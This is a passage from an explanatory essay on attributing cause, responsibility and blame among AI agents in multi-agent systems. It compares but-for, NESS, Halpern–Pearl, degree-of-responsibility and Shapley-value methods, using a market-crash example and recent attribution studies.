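| Causal inversion | 50 failed runs after a repair |
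| TraceElephant | up to three candidate steps per failure, watching only the next three steps |
| DoVer | edited runs, three times each |

DoVer, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, gives the most detailed results. They split each failed run into its separate attempts and had a model guess the error in each one. They then edited the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point and let the team continue. They counted a guess as validated if at least two of three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the team carried out the edit but made little or no progress.

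Of 234 guesses about Magentic-One failures, the researchers validated 49, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The remaining 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't followed the edited instruction. In one case, the web browser was supposed to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so, which no correction to a message could have fixed. After the researchers added that tool and improved PDF handling, edits could fix three previously inconclusive cases.

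Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that several different edits could each rescue the same run, so a validated guess doesn't prove there was a unique culprit either. They compared DoVer mainly with methods that critique the final answer, and not with runs resumed from the same point without an edit, so some rescues may also be luck. Who&When's published logs don't contain enough information to restart a run, so the researchers generated new failures on the same tasks, and their results therefore don't confirm Who&When's labels.

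Ma, Zhu and colleagues controlled for luck. Runs succeeded 38% of the time with repairs based on their diagnosis, compared with 18% with random edits and 15% with no repair. The diagnosis was therefore useful, but about six in ten of the runs repaired with it still failed.

### From a team to a population

These methods depend on the shared task, because it determines which actions are correct. The Researcher, for example, should have returned $48 million. The hundred sellers have no common task, and selling on bad news may have been the right decision for each of them. Even if an investigator declared that everyone should have held, there would be no decisive error on the day with 80 sales, because no seller passed the but-for test. Where no single correction would fix the failure, Wang and colleagues extend the definition to the error whose correction reduces the failure most. Each sale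 adds one to the count, so all 80 would tie.

Looking for the point of no return does identify a culprit, but the choice is arbitrary. After 40 fast agents have sold, the slow agents could still hold, so the crash isn't inevitable until the second step, when 40 of them sell at once. Under the definition, only one agent acts at a time, so the analyst has to put those 40 sales in order. The culprit is then the twentieth slow agent to sell, whose sale is the sixtieth overall, and a different order produces a different culprit.

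Tracing the spread of an error wouldn't help much, because the sellers exchange no messages and only the news feed connects them. A language model that read the log would probably name a seller anyway. The Who&When prompt for reading the whole log requires the model to pick one agent even if none made an obvious mistake. Each of the benchmark's 184 labels also names an agent, so a high score can't show that a method would recognise a harm with no single culprit.

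## Harms with several sufficient causes, and degrees of responsibility

On the day with 80 sales, no seller passes the but-for test, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the sales contributed to the crash. Lawyers and philosophers faced this problem long before trading programs existed. Most of their solutions still compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but the investigator can first hold some facts fixed or change others.

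### Overdetermination and preemption

The but-for test fails when a harm has a backup cause. The backup may take effect along with the first cause, which is called overdetermination. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a forest fire in which an arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned if either one had been absent, so neither passes the test. The 80 sales have the same structure, with 20 more sales than were needed to cause the harm.

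In preemption, one cause produces the harm before a backup cause can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw fails the but-for test. Yet nearly everyone would say that she broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

Intuitions are less clear about a puzzle that Dastani (2025), in *Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems*, credits to McLaughlin's *Proximate Cause* (1925). A traveller with two enemies needs water to survive a desert crossing. The night before the journey, one enemy poisons the water in the traveller's canteen. Later the other empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. The traveller would still have died of thirst without the poison, and would have died of poison if the second enemy had not emptied the canteen,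 so neither enemy's act is a but-for cause of the death.

### The NESS test

American tort law offers a solution in the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. An act is a cause under this test if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. This means that some set of conditions that actually held was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without the act.

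Any set of 60 of the 80 sales that includes a given seller's sale was enough to break the floor, but the other 59 alone would not have been. Every seller therefore passes the test, as do the match and the lightning.

The desert case is harder because the result depends on what "sufficient" means. An empty canteen, a long crossing and no other water were enough to kill the traveller, and they would not have been enough if the second enemy hadn't emptied the canteen, so the second enemy passes the test. A matching set for the poisoner would have to include the traveller drinking the poison, which never happened. But if "sufficient" only means that death was bound to follow, then poisoned water and a traveller who depended on it were also sufficient, and the poisoner passes too. Halpern (2014) considers this kind of ambiguity a weakness of definitions in ordinary English in *Cause, Responsibility,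 and Blame*. Earlier, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gave a formal version of the NESS test and showed that it agrees with his and Pearl's definition of cause under certain conditions, which held in all the examples they had considered.

### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. It applies to a causal model, which lists the variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on the others. Under the modified version, a set of acts X = x is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

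1. The acts and the harm both happened.
2. For some other values x′ of the acts and some set W of other variables, the harm would not have happened under do(X = x′, W = w), where w stands for the values that W actually had.
3. No smaller set of these acts meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test applied to a set of acts. Otherwise, the investigator holds some facts as they were and then applies the test. Condition 3 removes irrelevant acts, so if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match and sneezing doesn't count as another cause.

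In the bottle example, we freeze the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock still hadn't hit, the bottle would have survived, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Freezing facts doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does. The desert example works the same way once the model includes a variable for whether the traveller drinks poison. With that variable frozen at "no", the traveller would have lived if the second enemy had left the canteen alone, so emptying it is a cause and poisoning it is not.

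Freezing doesn't help with the sellers, because the other sales did happen and were enough to cause the harm without any one seller's sale. But the investigator can change several sales at once. Preventing the harm requires removing at least 21 sales, and any 21 will do, so any 21 sellers together are a cause and each seller is part of one.

| Case | But-for test, one act at a time | NESS test | Modified Halpern–Pearl definition |
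|---|---|---|---|
| 80 sellers | nobody | each seller | any 21 sellers together |
| fire, with either source enough | neither | both | match and lightning together |
| desert traveller | neither | the enemy who emptied the canteen, and perhaps the poisoner | the enemy who emptied the canteen |

The two older versions of the definition also let the investigator give other variables values they never had, for instance by supposing that Billy hadn't thrown. This made each seller a cause individually, but it had strange side effects. If A beat B by 17 votes to 2 and a third candidate got none, the older versions, unlike the modified one, counted the two votes for B as causes of A's victory. They did so because those votes could have mattered if eight of A's supporters had switched to the third candidate.

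However, freezing facts can also require strange scenarios. The desert result depends on imagining a canteen full of poisoned water and a traveller who neither drinks poison nor goes thirsty. Chockler and Halpern raised a similar worry about a perfectly aimed rock that somehow misses. Dastani avoids such scenarios by considering only what agents could have done. On that account, a group is responsible if it could have prevented the outcome and no smaller group within it could. Neither enemy alone could have saved the traveller, so the two are responsible together. This answer is probably more useful for preventing such deaths, since stopping only the second enemy would not have saved the traveller.

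### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions treat a seller on a day with 61 sales much like a seller on a day with 100, although the first came much closer to making a difference. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how close. It is 0 for an act that isn't a cause, and otherwise

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on this act.

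Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001 to 0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/501.

On the day with 80 sales, the crash would depend on a given seller only if 20 of the others had held, so each seller's degree of responsibility is 1/21.

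| Agents that sold | Others that would have to hold | Degree of each seller |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 61 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 80 | 20 | 1/21 |
| 100 | 40 | 1/41 |

The degree of responsibility falls fastest at the start, since one unnecessary sale halves it. An operator with 60 selling programs could therefore halve each one's responsibility by adding another. But the degree never reaches zero, so sellers can't escape responsibility entirely by acting in large numbers.

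Degrees of responsibility also resolve the revenue example from the last section. The Researcher's error and the Checker's error were each decisive, so both agents have a degree of 1.

### Blame depends on what the agent knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know everything relevant about what happened. The degree of blame, introduced at the start, instead averages over the situations that the agent considered possible:

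degree of blame = sum over situations of P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. When they all fire and the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

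Suppose a seller expects each of the other 99 agents to sell independently with probability 0.6. Its degree of blame for selling, averaged over every possible number of other sellers, is about 0.20, four times its actual responsibility on the day with 80 sales. If it expects the others to sell with probability 0.8, a crash is almost certain, but its degree of blame is only about 0.05. A seller that is sure everyone else will sell gets less blame than one that thinks the outcome is uncertain, which is uncomfortably close to the excuse that the crash would have happened anyway.

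The degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs we use. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for a patient may have a low degree of blame, but a court may care more about what the doctor should have known. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so they don't offer the degree of blame as a measure of moral guilt.

### Agents that respond to what they see

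The examples so far mostly involve agents that act once. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents that act repeatedly, each seeing only part of the situation. The paper shows that earlier definitions can give wrong results because they ignore why an agent acted as it did.

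In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test is therefore poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time. Counting the harmless second action as part of the cause is odd. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second action fixed, which leaves the first as the cause.

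The modified definition also has trouble when one agent responds to another's choice. Suppose an assassin will poison whichever of the victim's drinks a bodyguard hasn't protected with an antidote. The bodyguard protects the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If we freeze the assassin's choice of wine, the bodyguard's choice becomes a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked. But if the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard couldn't have prevented the death.

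Triantafyllou and colleagues begin with a smallest set of actions whose joint change would have prevented the harm. They then compare the information each agent had when it acted with what it would have had in the changed run. An action is part of the cause if the information is the same in both; otherwise, it is only a condition under which the others are a cause. This method identifies the first poisoning as the cause in one example and the assassin's choice of wine in the other.

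How other agents respond also greatly affects the sellers' degrees of responsibility. When the slow agents sell only after a price dip, each of the 40 fast sales is a but-for cause, so each fast seller has a degree of 1. Once the price has dipped, 21 slow agents would have to refrain from selling to keep it above the floor, so each slow seller has a degree of 1/21. If the slow agents read the news feed instead, all 80 sellers have a degree of 1/21.

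Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a way for an agent to reduce its own degree of responsibility. An assassin that would poison the water only once has a degree of 1. One that would try again has a degree of 1/2, because preventing the harm requires a second change. A developer could exploit this by programming an agent to retry. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this incentive by not counting an agent's own fallback actions, so both assassins have a degree of 1.

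To see how often the definitions differ, they simulated a card game between two teams of two and analysed 250 games that one team had failed to win. When each player had six cards, the team took 12 actions. In at least half of those games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more actions as part of a cause although the agents would have had different information in the changed run. Correcting the problems the researchers had identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula. Because the researchers judged errors by their own criteria, the results show that the choice of definition can matter a lot, but not that the new one is right. The researchers also knew every player's rule and every random draw, which an investigator of a real incident rarely would.

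### Audita: grading causes from a signed record

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply degrees of responsibility to teams of AI agents, including ones that direct factory machines. Their system records every message with its author's signature, the effect the author intends, and references to the earlier messages that prompted it. It seals the record at regular intervals so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

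After a harm, the software traces these references back from the outcome. A *production gate* discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which disposes of preempted causes such as the poison in the emptied canteen. The software then searches for causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and grades each one

1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of messages in the cause and |W| the number of frozen facts. An agent receives the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. A command that an agent had a duty to send but didn't, such as an order to halt, also counts as a possible cause. Finally, the software reruns events with the cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.

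Du and Chen distinguish causal involvement from culpability. Others can make an innocent agent causally involved in a harm, but an agent is culpable only if its own recorded conduct breached a duty.

The system was tested on teams that solved school mathematics problems and on a simulated factory with accidents modelled on 42 public records. The table gives the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility, so lower values are better.

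| Method | Mathematics teams | Simulated factory |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| changing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |

These comparisons favour Audita because the true degrees follow the same definitions of cause and duty that the software uses, so the perfect score in the factory mainly confirms that the software calculates what it should. With a smaller language model on the mathematics teams, the Shapley value came closer to the true degrees than Audita did (0.041 against 0.111).

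Other results depend less on the scoring. In 138 of the 145 failures in the mathematics tests, the cause included both an agent that made a mistake and the agent that combined the answers, so a label naming only one agent would have been incomplete. In 300 factory accidents where no agent was at fault, Audita named none. Language models given the same logs named an agent every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This supports the suspicion that a language model would name a seller if asked who caused the crash.

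The guarantees depend on three assumptions. The system must be exactly repeatable. Hosted models generally aren't, so for them the replay gives only statistical support. Nobody can have stolen an agent's signing key. Most importantly for a population of agents, all influence between them must pass through the recorded channel, because the software can't detect influence outside it. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, the software missed 0.157 of the responsibility but didn't shift that share onto other agents.

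The sellers exchange no messages. If the slow agents watched the price and nobody recorded it as a message to them, Audita could not detect that each fast sale was decisive. A shared language model is also outside the channel. Like the methods in the last section, Audita loses its advantage when it has only a finished log. On Who&When, a version without replays or signatures identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models reading the same logs.

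### Do degrees survive under the modified definition?

Du and Chen combine Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility with the modified definition of cause. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue in *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harms by AI agents, that the two are incompatible. In the formula 1/(k + 1), k is the number of facts that the investigator changes to values they never had. Under the modified definition, the investigator only freezes facts at their actual values, so there are no such changes to count. Sardianos and colleagues instead report the number of agents whose inaction they had to freeze, and don't call it a degree of responsibility.

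The original formula for the degree of responsibility doesn't carry over unchanged to the later definitions. Du and Chen instead count the acts in the cause and the frozen facts. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a similar count and credit Halpern with adapting the degree to the later definitions. For the sellers, both the original count and the new one give a degree of 1/21, the original by changing 20 other sales and the new one from a cause made up of 21 sales. The two counts agree in any simple model where each agent either acts or doesn't, the agents don't respond to each other, and an additional act never prevents the harm.

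The original and modified definitions can disagree when an agent could have done more or less of something. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. If A had dumped only 50 kg, B's pollution would have made the difference. If A could have done so, B's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under the original definition. Under the modified one, B's degree is 0, because only A's act passes the but-for test and B's isn't part of any cause. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor, so the newer definition isn't always an improvement.

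The dispute is therefore about whether to call the new count a degree of responsibility. For the sellers, it matters more that HANSARD's tests, as described, change one event or agent at a time, so they would identify none of the 80 sales as a cause. Only HANSARD's separate index of group-dependent harm would detect the crash.

### Cost, choice of model and human judgement

Halpern proved that even under the modified definition, deciding whether a single act is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Audita could handle about eight candidates in one second, and its computing time doubled with each additional one. At that rate, 80 candidates would take over 100 trillion years. The sellers' degrees are easy to work out only because the sellers are interchangeable. Sardianos and colleagues suggest limiting the search to a stated size and reporting a failed search as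 "no cause found" up to that size, never as proof of innocence.

The analyst's choice of variables can matter as much as the facts. In the fire example, the match and the lightning are jointly a cause. But if the model includes a variable for whether the match started the fire without lightning, we can freeze that variable at "no", and the lightning, not the arsonist's match, becomes the only cause. Halpern considers this a strength because it shifts the argument to which model best describes the world. But in a lawsuit, each side would have an incentive to propose the model that clears its own client, and the definition provides no way to choose between them.

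Degrees of responsibility match people's judgements only roughly. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants rated how responsible each member of a group was for the result of a game. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's degree predicted the ratings better than a simple counterfactual test did. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) also describes the match as qualitative. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure consistently agreed with people's judgements about sequences of decisions. Some disagreement may be welcome, because Carro and Lagnado found a bias towards blaming humans over AI systems.

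A more serious problem is that the degree depends only on the smallest set of changes. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, give an example with three players, in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. Suppose that, among the sellers, one large agent sells 20 units, 60 small agents sell one unit each, and the floor breaks at 60 units. The large agent and any one small agent could together have prevented the break, so all 61 have a degree of 1/2. The large agent sold twenty times as much as any other and belongs to all 60 pairs, but the degree doesn't reflect either fact.

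Degrees of responsibility also do not add up to 1. They total about 3.8 on the day with 80 sales, and would total 60 if exactly 60 agents had sold. A court could use them to compare how close each seller came to being decisive, but it would need shares that add up to 1 to divide the cost of the crash.

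## Dividing a harm into shares with the Shapley value

Shapley values always add up to the total, unlike degrees of responsibility. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's joint winnings among its players, and the same calculation can divide a loss.

### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the harm that results when only the agents in group S act as they did and all the others do something harmless instead. With nobody in the group, v is 0. Adding agent i to the group changes the harm by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the agent's marginal contribution to that group. With n agents, agent i's Shapley value is

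φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula thus adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes on arrival.

No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

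- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole harm.
- Symmetry: two agents that contribute equally to every group get equal shares.
- Nullity: an agent that never changes the harm gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a harm is the sum of two others, so is each agent's share of it.

Suppose agent A sells 2 units, B and C sell 1 unit each, and the price floor breaks when total sales reach 3 units. The three agents can arrive in six orders.

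| Order | Agent that breaks the floor |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's share is 4/6 and the others' shares are 1/6 each. A sold half the units but is assigned two-thirds of the harm, because the floor can't break without A.

On the day with 80 sales, the sixtieth seller to arrive contributes the whole crash in every ordering. Each of the 80 sellers is equally likely to be sixtieth, so each has a share of 1/80. The 20 agents that held have a share of 0. These shares barely reflect how close any seller came to preventing the crash. If exactly 60 agents had sold, each seller could have prevented it by holding, yet each one's share would rise only from 1.25% to 1.7%. Each seller's degree of responsibility, by contrast, is 1/21 with 80 sellers and 1 with 60.

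Unlike the degree of responsibility, Shapley values reflect size in the example where one large agent sold 20 units and 60 small agents sold one unit each. The large agent breaks the floor if between 40 and 59 small agents arrive before it, which happens in 20 of its 61 possible positions. Its share is therefore 33%, and each small agent's is 1.1%. Its operator could reduce that 33% to a combined 25% by having twenty programs sell one unit each, although the market would receive the same orders.

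Efficiency also means that the listed players' shares must add up to the entire harm, but the axioms don't determine who or what belongs on the list. If the analyst lists the bad news as a player alongside the 80 sellers, and nobody sells without it, the news gets 26% of the harm and each seller's share falls from 1.25% to 0.93%.

### What it means to add an agent

Most of the groups in the formula never acted without the other agents, so an analyst has to work out what would have happened if they had. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such methods value agents using altered executions rather than the original run. The analyst must therefore choose a substitute action for each absent agent and decide whether the remaining agents repeat their recorded actions or respond to what they now see.

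Both choices can change the shares completely. In the earlier example, the 40 slow agents sold only because the price had dipped, and the dip required all 40 fast sales.

| Absent agents | Agents that are present | Each fast seller | Each slow seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | repeat their recorded acts | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| hold | respond to the price | 2.5% | almost 0 |
| sell one step later | repeat their recorded acts | 0 | 2.5% |

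If the slow agents can respond, none of them sells until all 40 fast agents have arrived, so the last fast agent to arrive almost always triggers the crash. If the substitute is a delay, a fast agent's delayed sale still counts, but a slow agent's comes too late. The shares in all three rows satisfy the Shapley axioms.

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in teams of four to six language-model agents. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, they computed each agent's Shapley value in two ways, by removing the agent and by running it on a different model. In teams with an orchestrator, removal concentrated the shares on a few agents, since such a team can't work without its orchestrator. Changing the model spread the shares more evenly. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, evenness was 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for a change of model.

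They also tried using a language model to predict what would happen without an agent, which takes far less compute than running the team again. The predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed.

An agent's share also depends on which outcome is measured. Lu and colleagues replaced one agent's model at a time in a team of medical agents. The ranking of agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by their effect on a medical ethics test.

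Averaging over groups helps when agents duplicate each other. In one office-work team, two agents had the same role, and removing any single agent from the full team usually made almost no difference. The Shapley values still reflected what agents added to smaller groups. For the same reason, the 80 sellers have positive shares although none of them passes the but-for test.

### Other ways to divide blame

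*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares the Shapley value with four other rules for dividing the gap between how well a team did and how well it could have done. For each group of agents, the paper calculates how much of the gap would have closed if that group alone had behaved as well as possible.

The table applies their five rules to the sellers, with holding as the best behaviour. It gives the total blame as a percentage of the harm.

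| Rule | An agent's blame | 60 sellers | 80 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal contribution | what it could have prevented alone | 6,000% | 0 |
| max-efficient rationality | as much as possible, without blaming any group for more than it could have prevented | 100% | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | average marginal contribution, with all groups weighted equally | almost 0 | 0.04% |
| Shapley value | average marginal contribution over all orders | 100% | 100% |
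| average participation | an equal part of what each of its groups could have prevented, averaged over all groups | 100% | almost 100% |

Marginal contribution is a numerical version of the but-for test. If a crash takes 60 sellers, marginal contribution assigns the whole crash to each seller when exactly 60 sell, and none of it to anyone when 80 sell. The Banzhaf index is close to zero in both cases because, with so many agents, few of the possible groups are exactly one seller short of causing the crash. In other cases the index assigns too much. If any two of four agents could have prevented a harm, but no one alone could, their shares add up to 150% of it.

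Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule for assigning blame can always divide the whole harm, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents that contribute nothing, and avoid giving an agent more blame for behaving in a way that improves the team's results while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The Shapley value meets the first three requirements, so it must sometimes give an agent more blame for such an improvement. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore introduced average participation, which leaves some of the harm unassigned in order to meet a weaker version of the fourth requirement.

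They demonstrated the problem with two agents steering one vehicle across a grid. Agent A1 chose the moves, and A2 could override them, but each override carried a penalty. A2 planned its overrides using an estimate of how often A1 acted well, so it performed best when the estimate was correct. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned A2 the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index assigned it less when its estimate was wrong, probably because both also consider runs in which A1 behaves perfectly and A2's overrides are wasted. A developer who wanted a low Shapley share could therefore have an incentive to make A2 perform worse.

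An investigator who is unsure how the agents behaved can use a best guess or give each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence. In the experiments, the best guess tended to over-blame agents. The lowest share avoids this but leaves part of the harm unassigned, and more of it as uncertainty grows. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no rule is best for every purpose. A court that has to recover the full cost of a crash would find it hard to give up efficiency, while a regulator trying to improve future behaviour has more reason to prefer a rule that never penalises improvement.

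### Shapley values for simulated crashes

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the Shapley value to emergent harm in three simulations with language-model agents. In an economy, 10 agents decided whether to work and how much to spend. In a stock market, 10 agents traded ten industry indices. In a social network, 20 agents posted and reacted to posts. The harms were, respectively, unstable inflation, unstable prices and polarised beliefs. An extreme event began when a measure of the harm crossed a threshold set by experts.

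The players in their game are single actions, so an agent that acts at 30 steps counts as 30 players. Experts chose a safe substitute action for each simulation: working and spending 80%, holding all shares, or doing nothing. To value a group of actions, the researchers replayed those actions, replaced all others with the safe one, and let the simulated prices or beliefs develop. Agents therefore never respond to a change, as in the first row of the table of fast and slow sellers. If one agent provokes another into panic selling, the method credits the seller's action with its effect on prices, even if the seller would not have sold without the provocation.

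A typical run contained between 270 and 410 actions, far too many to evaluate every group, so the researchers averaged over 1,000 random orders instead. They checked this method on small runs with 4 agents and 5 steps, where they could compute the exact values. The estimates scored between 0.991 and 0.999 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. This is reassuring, but the same check is impossible on the full runs, which had more than ten times as many actions.

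To test the scores, they replaced the three or ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the final risk fell. The comparison methods included random scores, two methods that ask a language model, and AgenTracer, the trained model described earlier. The table shows some of the percentage falls in risk from replacing three actions.

| Simulation and model | Random | AgenTracer | Shapley value |
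|---|---|---|---|
| economy, GPT-4o mini | −3.5 | 5.3 | 36.3 |
| economy, Qwen-Plus | −86.4 | −69.7 | −32.1 |
| market, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.3 | 25.5 | 46.2 |
| market, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 44.9 | 17.0 |
| social network, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

The Shapley value did best in 24 of 30 comparisons and AgenTracer in the other six, four of them in the social network. One set of market results may be a copying error, because all five figures for GPT-4o mini reappear exactly under Claude 3 Haiku. The test also favours the Shapley value, because the Shapley scores come from the same simulator and safe actions that the test uses. It would have been more informative to compare the Shapley value with the effect of replacing each action on its own, which takes much less computation.

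In the economy run by Qwen-Plus, replacing the three most "dangerous" actions raised the risk by 32%. A Shapley value is an average over groups of every size, so it doesn't predict what happens when a few actions change and the rest stay the same. A regulator choosing whom to restrain should test that change directly.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that "extreme events are typically driven by a small subset of agents". Their evidence is the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores, which is 0 if all agents have equal scores and approaches 1 if one agent has the entire total. It averaged 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market, and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network, depending on the model.

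These values are too low for so strong a claim. A Gini of 0.4 would result if half the agents carried 90% of the total, and half is not a small subset. Random scores would also be uneven. If they were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, their absolute values would have a Gini of about 0.37 with 10 agents and 0.39 with 20. The social network's scores are no more concentrated than random scores would be, and the market's are only a little more concentrated. The economy's 0.61 supports the claim better, since it would result if two of ten agents carried 81% of the total. But the calculation ignores whether a score is positive or negative, so an agent that did a lot to *prevent* the crisis also counts as one of the few that drove it.

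### Shares for a million users

Running a simulation again for thousands of groups is impractical with a million agents. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns altogether by using the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that vary smoothly. It describes each agent i by a few recorded numbers z_{i,d} and the population's behaviour by a formula f of all those numbers. It then scales everyone's numbers up together from zero to their actual values, and credits each agent with the effect of its own increases along the way:

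φᵢ = Σ_d z_{i,d} ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂z_{i,d}](τz) dτ.

The variable τ is the fraction of the way from zero. Suppose three agents have values 1, 1 and 2, and f is proportional to the sum of the pairwise products, which is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The integral gives each agent half of every product that includes its value, so the agents with value 1 get 1.5 each, or 30%, and the agent with value 2 gets 2, or 40%.

The study used public data from the social network Bluesky for 7 to 20 April 2026, covering 1,671,587 active users and five topics. For each topic, it counted each user's followers, posts on the topic and replies to those posts, then added 1 to each count and took the logarithm. The main indicator, "heat", is log(1 + abc), where a, b and c are the population averages of these logarithms. For one million users, the calculation took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for 1,000 sampled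 orders.

On Mythos, a technology topic, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the attribution. The researchers then drew panels of 100 users from the most visible 5%, as a small study might. In these panels, users from that top 10% received 48%. The other indicators gave different figures.

| Indicator | Top 10%, all users | Top 10%, panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| average of the summed features | 17% | 96% |
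| heat | 24% | 48% |
| variance | 52% | 99% |
| Gini mean difference | 43% | 99% |

On the same data, changing the indicator moves the top tenth's share from 17% to 52%. The difference between the panels and the whole is less surprising, since about 20 of the 100 members are in the top 1% by followers. But random panels of 100 were also inaccurate, giving the top 1% a share of 0.8% on Mythos when the full figure was 3.7%. The average came close to the full figure only when panels had about 100,000 users.

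The study's theorem shows that if the indicator is an average of separate terms, one per agent, a small panel's shares can be converted into the full ones by multiplying them all by the same number. Other indicators have no such guarantee. In the three-agent example, a study that leaves out one of the agents with value 1 gives the remaining two 50% each. Their true shares are 30% and 40%, so no single factor can correct both. Rescaling also failed for all three indicators outside this class that the researchers tried on the Bluesky data. Even the best possible rescaling left an error of 10 to 30% for heat and around 90% or more for the other two. Rescaling might still work for some other indicators outside the class, since the theorem doesn't rule this out.

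Even where rescaling works, finding the factor requires the total for the whole population, which a small study usually lacks. Missing data is a worse problem when a crash occurs at a threshold. Someone with records of only 50 of the 80 sellers would calculate that those 50 sellers' sales could not break the floor, and would have no harm to divide.

The choice of starting point can also change the ranking of users. Measuring from zero or from the population average gave the same ranking. Measuring from users' first-day values, a natural choice for asking who drove the change, gave a ranking almost uncorrelated with the other (0.10), although the top ten barely changed.

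The study states that its shares are "not a claim of counterfactual causation". For heat, the integral reduces to the average of three fractions, which are the user's fractions of the total follower count, post count and reply count. A third of the total is therefore allocated by follower count alone, so a popular user who never mentioned the topic still receives a share. The formula also doesn't account for what other users would have done. If an account had stayed silent, the replies to it would not exist and some of the people who replied might have posted less, but f treats all of these counts as separate inputs.

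### Is a fair share a causal one?

Dividing a total fairly doesn't reveal what caused it, because the axioms apply to any v, including one that measures only prediction. Suppose all the agents read the same news feed, and v(S) is how much of the variation in a slow agent's sales we can predict from the earlier sales of the fast agents in S. The sales of all fifty fast agents together predict 80% of it, so each agent has a Shapley share of 1.6%. The division is fair even though no fast agent influences the slow one.

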